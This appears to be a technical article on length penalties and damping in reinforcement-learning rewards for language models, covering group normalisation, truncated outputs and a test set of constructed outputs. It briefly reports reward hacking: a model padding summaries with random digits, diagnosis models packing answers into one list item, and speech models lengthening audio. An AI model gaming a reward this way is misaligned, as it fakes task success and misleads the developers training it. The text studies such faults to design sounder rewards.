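Some developers keep the length penalty but apply it only to correct outputs. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write database queries. A query earns 1 if it returns the right result and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty on a correct output is zero up to 512 tokens, then rises steadily to 0.5 at 2,048 tokens, the maximum length. Even the longest correct output therefore scores higher than any wrong one, and shortening a wrong output doesn't raise its score.

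FrogNano's reward is similar. A finished, correct solution of n tokens earns

reward = 1 if n ≤ N

reward = 1 − α × ln(n/N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance. A correct solution that runs into a limit on tokens, turns or time earns 0.5, and a failure earns 0. Kim and colleagues added the length term in the third of five rounds of training because outputs kept growing, and report that it held length down without a noticeable loss of performance. The formula has no floor, so the settings matter. With α at 0.25, a finished solution more than 7.4 times as long as the allowance would earn less than one that ran into a limit.

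Li and colleagues show that this design is the same as multiplying when scores are only 0 or 1. Under both, a correct output earns 1 minus the penalty and a wrong one earns 0. The two designs differ once scores can fall in between, because the developer must choose a score that counts as success. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a long output loses 0.3. An output that scores 0.51 then gets 0.21, while an equally long one that scores 0.49 keeps its full 0.49, so the slightly worse output earns more. A threshold of full marks avoids this but leaves length unpenalised in every imperfect output. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds in chat training. All gave lower scores than ordinary GRPO, and answers became shorter than they had been before training.

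### What group normalisation does to damping

Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly amplify a small length correction. Suppose four outputs all score 0.8 against a 20-word reference and have 18, 19, 21 and 22 words. The ratio of counts reduces the longest output's reward by 9%, but its advantage is −1.49. The ratio of logarithms, the mildest count-based factor, reduces the reward by 3% and gives the same advantage. When scores are equal, making the factor gentler barely changes the advantages. A dead band prevents this because all four outputs keep the same reward, so length has no influence.

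Li and colleagues show that no choice of α can avoid this problem in a group where nearly all outputs are correct. The advantages must average zero, so correct answers that are longer than average get negative advantages. Li and colleagues therefore drop groups in which every output has the maximum score. They also set α with a short trial at the start of training, choosing the largest value at which an output with the group's best score and average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

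In the chat experiments, α was 0.00133. An answer twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one, yet the 8B model's answers stayed at about half the length they reached under GRPO. Length rose early in training, then fell once performance levelled off, probably because scores within each group became nearly equal and the ranking then depended on length.

Multiplying reduces the influence of length for a bad output in a group with better ones, but under partial credit every output in a group can have the same low score. If all transcriptions of a difficult page score 0.05, the common score cancels, and length has as much influence as it would if every transcription were perfect.

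The same arithmetic sets a limit on damping. Suppose every output in a group is padded to the same length, so that each gets the same factor g, with g above zero. The mean and the standard deviation are multiplied by g too, and

advantage = (g × r − g × mean) / (g × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

When all the outputs in a group have the same length, a length factor that multiplies the rewards cancels out of the advantages. Four outputs with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether they all have 20 words or all have 80. A subtracted amount also cancels, because it lowers each reward and the mean equally. Making the correction stronger doesn't change this. Damping affects the advantages only when the outputs differ in length. If three outputs have 80 words, one has 60 and all score 0.5, the ratio of counts gives the shorter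 one an advantage of +1.73.

GR3's length correction stays the same when every output doubles in length, because it depends on each output's length relative to the average. In versions of the training method that don't divide by the standard deviation, scaling down every reward by the same factor makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction.

A small experiment shows how training can get stuck in this way. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write 20-character summaries, with a reward that fell by one for every character above or below 20. The model began filling its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. Every output then had the same length, so all the advantages were zero and the model stopped improving. The numbers probably raised the reward at first, because 256 tokens of digits make 256 characters if each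 digit is a token, whereas 256 tokens of ordinary English make about a thousand.

### Penalties tied to a token budget

Many length penalties do not use a reference. *DAPO* (2025) describes a "soft overlong punishment" that begins a set interval before the maximum length. If the maximum is 16,000 tokens and the interval is 4,000, the penalty is 0 up to 12,000 tokens, 0.5 at 14,000, and 1 at 16,000 or more. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this type for a model that writes floor plans, with no bonus for outputs below the budget.

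Such a penalty limits computation and discourages endless output, but it doesn't depend on how long a correct output should be. With the settings above, an answer whose reference has 20 words could grow to 12,000 tokens without being penalised, while a complete and correct transcription of a very large table would lose up to 1. A method called L1 replaces the maximum with a target length and penalises outputs that are longer or shorter, but the developer or user still has to choose the target.

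### Whether to exclude truncated outputs from training

Developers disagree about *DAPO*'s other remedy for outputs that reach the token limit, which is to exclude them from the update.

The blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (kalomaze, 2026) objects to this practice, arguing that excluding an unwanted output does not train the model to avoid it. Nothing is excluded when people use the model, so training measures success on a more favourable set of outputs than they will see. The post adds that *DAPO* computes the advantages before excluding anything, so the excluded outputs still affect the average.

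The training signal depends on whether truncated outputs are excluded before or after the advantages are computed. Suppose two outputs finish and earn 1, while two are truncated at the length limit and earn 0. The finished outputs get an advantage of +1 and the truncated ones −1. Excluding the truncated outputs after this step keeps the push towards the finished ones but removes the push against the truncated ones. Excluding them before it would leave two equal rewards and no signal. For this reason, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) includes truncated outputs when computing advantages and excludes them only from the update.

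The clearest evidence for kalomaze's objection comes from *EasyPPO* (2026). It uses PPO, an older method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the researchers excluded truncated outputs from the training of both the model and the critic, reward rose among finished outputs, but the share of truncated outputs approached 100% and overall reward stayed low. The critic was predicting the reward of outputs that finish, so its predictions didn't account for the reward lost by not finishing. Training both networks on all outputs also caused repeated collapses, so *EasyPPO* excludes truncated outputs from the model's update but keeps them for the critic's.

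In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), excluding overlong outputs brought no benefit and increased their share, possibly because many of them were repetitive. The researchers went back to giving them a negative reward. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s remedies, exclusion and a soft penalty, on a number puzzle. Neither improved performance, though exclusion produced the longest outputs and the soft penalty the shortest.

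The token limit may explain some of the disagreement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), exclusion helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and hurt with a limit of 32,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 it found that outputs became longer. A tight limit cuts off many outputs that would have been correct, whereas the outputs that exceed a generous limit may be mostly repetitive. However, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* cites another study that found no clear benefit at 8,000.

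A limit that is too tight can also make exclusion fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which good outputs regularly reached the limit. Excluding them discarded most of the data, the few outputs left in each group rarely differed in reward, and learning stalled. Raising the limit solved the problem.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on programming models, excludes a truncated output only if it meets further conditions, such as not being repetitive. Training was more stable and final performance was higher than when excluding all truncated outputs or none. FrogNano's reward excludes no outputs and instead gives half credit to correct but truncated solutions.

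Partial credit makes it easier to decide how to treat truncated outputs, because the metric can score whatever they contain. A transcription that reaches the limit halfway down the page scores about 0.5, so developers don't have to discard it or count it as a complete failure. They may still want to deduct something for not finishing.

### What length cannot show

Length damping leaves several problems that need other measures.

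| Problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler of the right length | Match each output item with at most one reference item | The output must divide into items, and correct items missing from the reference count as errors |
| Repetition | Check for repeated phrases | Text that really repeats, such as a form, loses credit, and slightly altered copies escape |
| Correct answers of unusual length | Use several references and the closest length | People must write them, and padding up to the longest one is free |
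| No reference length | Use pass-or-fail tests of the content | Someone must write the tests, and text that no test covers is free |
| Padding in a unit that the reward doesn't count | Measure length in every unit that can grow | Developers must set more thresholds |

*GroundingPI* (2026) uses one-to-one matching for a model that finds and reads text in images. Its reward pairs predictions with reference texts so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then calculates 2 × total similarity / (number of predictions + number of references). Suppose an image has four different pieces of text and the model returns the same correct one four times. If every prediction could match any reference, all four would count as correct. With one-to-one matching, only one does, and the score is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. A length factor would not have changed the score, because the number of predictions equals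 the number of references. The reward also subtracts up to 0.20 for duplicate, surplus and invalid predictions. Matching is harder to apply to a long answer in prose, because a program must first decide where one item ends and the next begins.

Rangapur and colleagues penalise several forms of repetition separately in OCRia-1's reward. One penalty measures the share of repeated phrases, another detects content that the model writes twice, and a third applies to outputs of more than 20,000 characters that are over 80% repetition. A single check could miss a page that the model transcribes correctly and then transcribes again.

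Using several references helps avoid penalising correct answers that are unusually long. If the references have 20 and 30 words, a correct 30-word answer keeps all its credit under the ratio of counts, compared with 67% if the 20-word reference were the only one. But a 20-word answer padded with 10 more words of filler also keeps all its credit for length, so the metric itself has to penalise the filler.

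Padding is easy to overlook when it occurs in a unit that developers don't count, because the length they monitor may look normal. For instance, diagnosis models packed several answers into one list item. Speech may be another example. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) trains a model to read Japanese aloud. A speech recogniser transcribes the output into kana, characters that represent sounds, and the reward depends on errors in the transcript. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, average output length more than doubled within a few thousand training steps. With a reward based on ordinary Japanese spelling, length changed only moderately.

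A kana transcript doesn't record pauses or drawn-out sounds, so the extra audio may not have lowered the reward, but that alone doesn't explain why the model produced it. Adding the penalty for moving away from the starting model largely stopped the growth. This penalty doesn't require measuring length, but it can also hold back useful learning, which is why *AffectGPT-R1* removed it.

### A test set for partial-credit rewards

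Constructed outputs like those Rangapur and colleagues used can reveal many of these faults. The table uses a 20-word reference and gives the rank each output should have. The other columns show recall alone, recall with three of the factors from the first table, and recall minus 0.01 per word.

| Output | Rank it should have | Recall | × fixed Gaussian | × ratio of counts | × gate | − 0.01 per word |
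|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reference | First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| First 75% | Below the whole reference | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| First 50% | Below the first 75% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| First 25% | Below the first 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Empty | Below the first 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference written twice | Below the whole reference, above empty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
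| Reference plus 60 words of filler | Below the whole reference, above empty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| First 50% plus 10 words of filler | No higher than the first 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 words of filler | No higher than empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The right ranking of the duplicated and padded outputs among the truncated ones depends on the task. A reader may prefer a complete page with rubbish after it to half a page, but half a page may be better if a program loads the text into a database.

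Recall alone fails because it gives the duplicated and padded outputs full marks. The fixed Gaussian and the gate fail because they score half an answer followed by filler higher than the half answer alone, as BLEU can. Both also give the complete answer with 60 words of filler the same score as an empty output, or a score so close that the difference would hardly affect training.

Recall multiplied by the ratio of counts passes every test, but only barely on the half answer with filler. The product is GLEU's formula applied to single words, so it gives that output the same score as the half answer alone.

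Subtracting 0.01 per word also passes the tests, and it is the only method here that lowers the score for filler within the reference's length. But it passes only because each correct word of a 20-word reference adds 0.05 to the score, five times the penalty. With a 100-word reference, each correct word adds 0.01, which the penalty cancels, so a perfect answer scores 0, the same as an empty one. With a 200-word reference, a perfect answer scores −1. Developers therefore need to run the tests on references as short and as long as those used in training.
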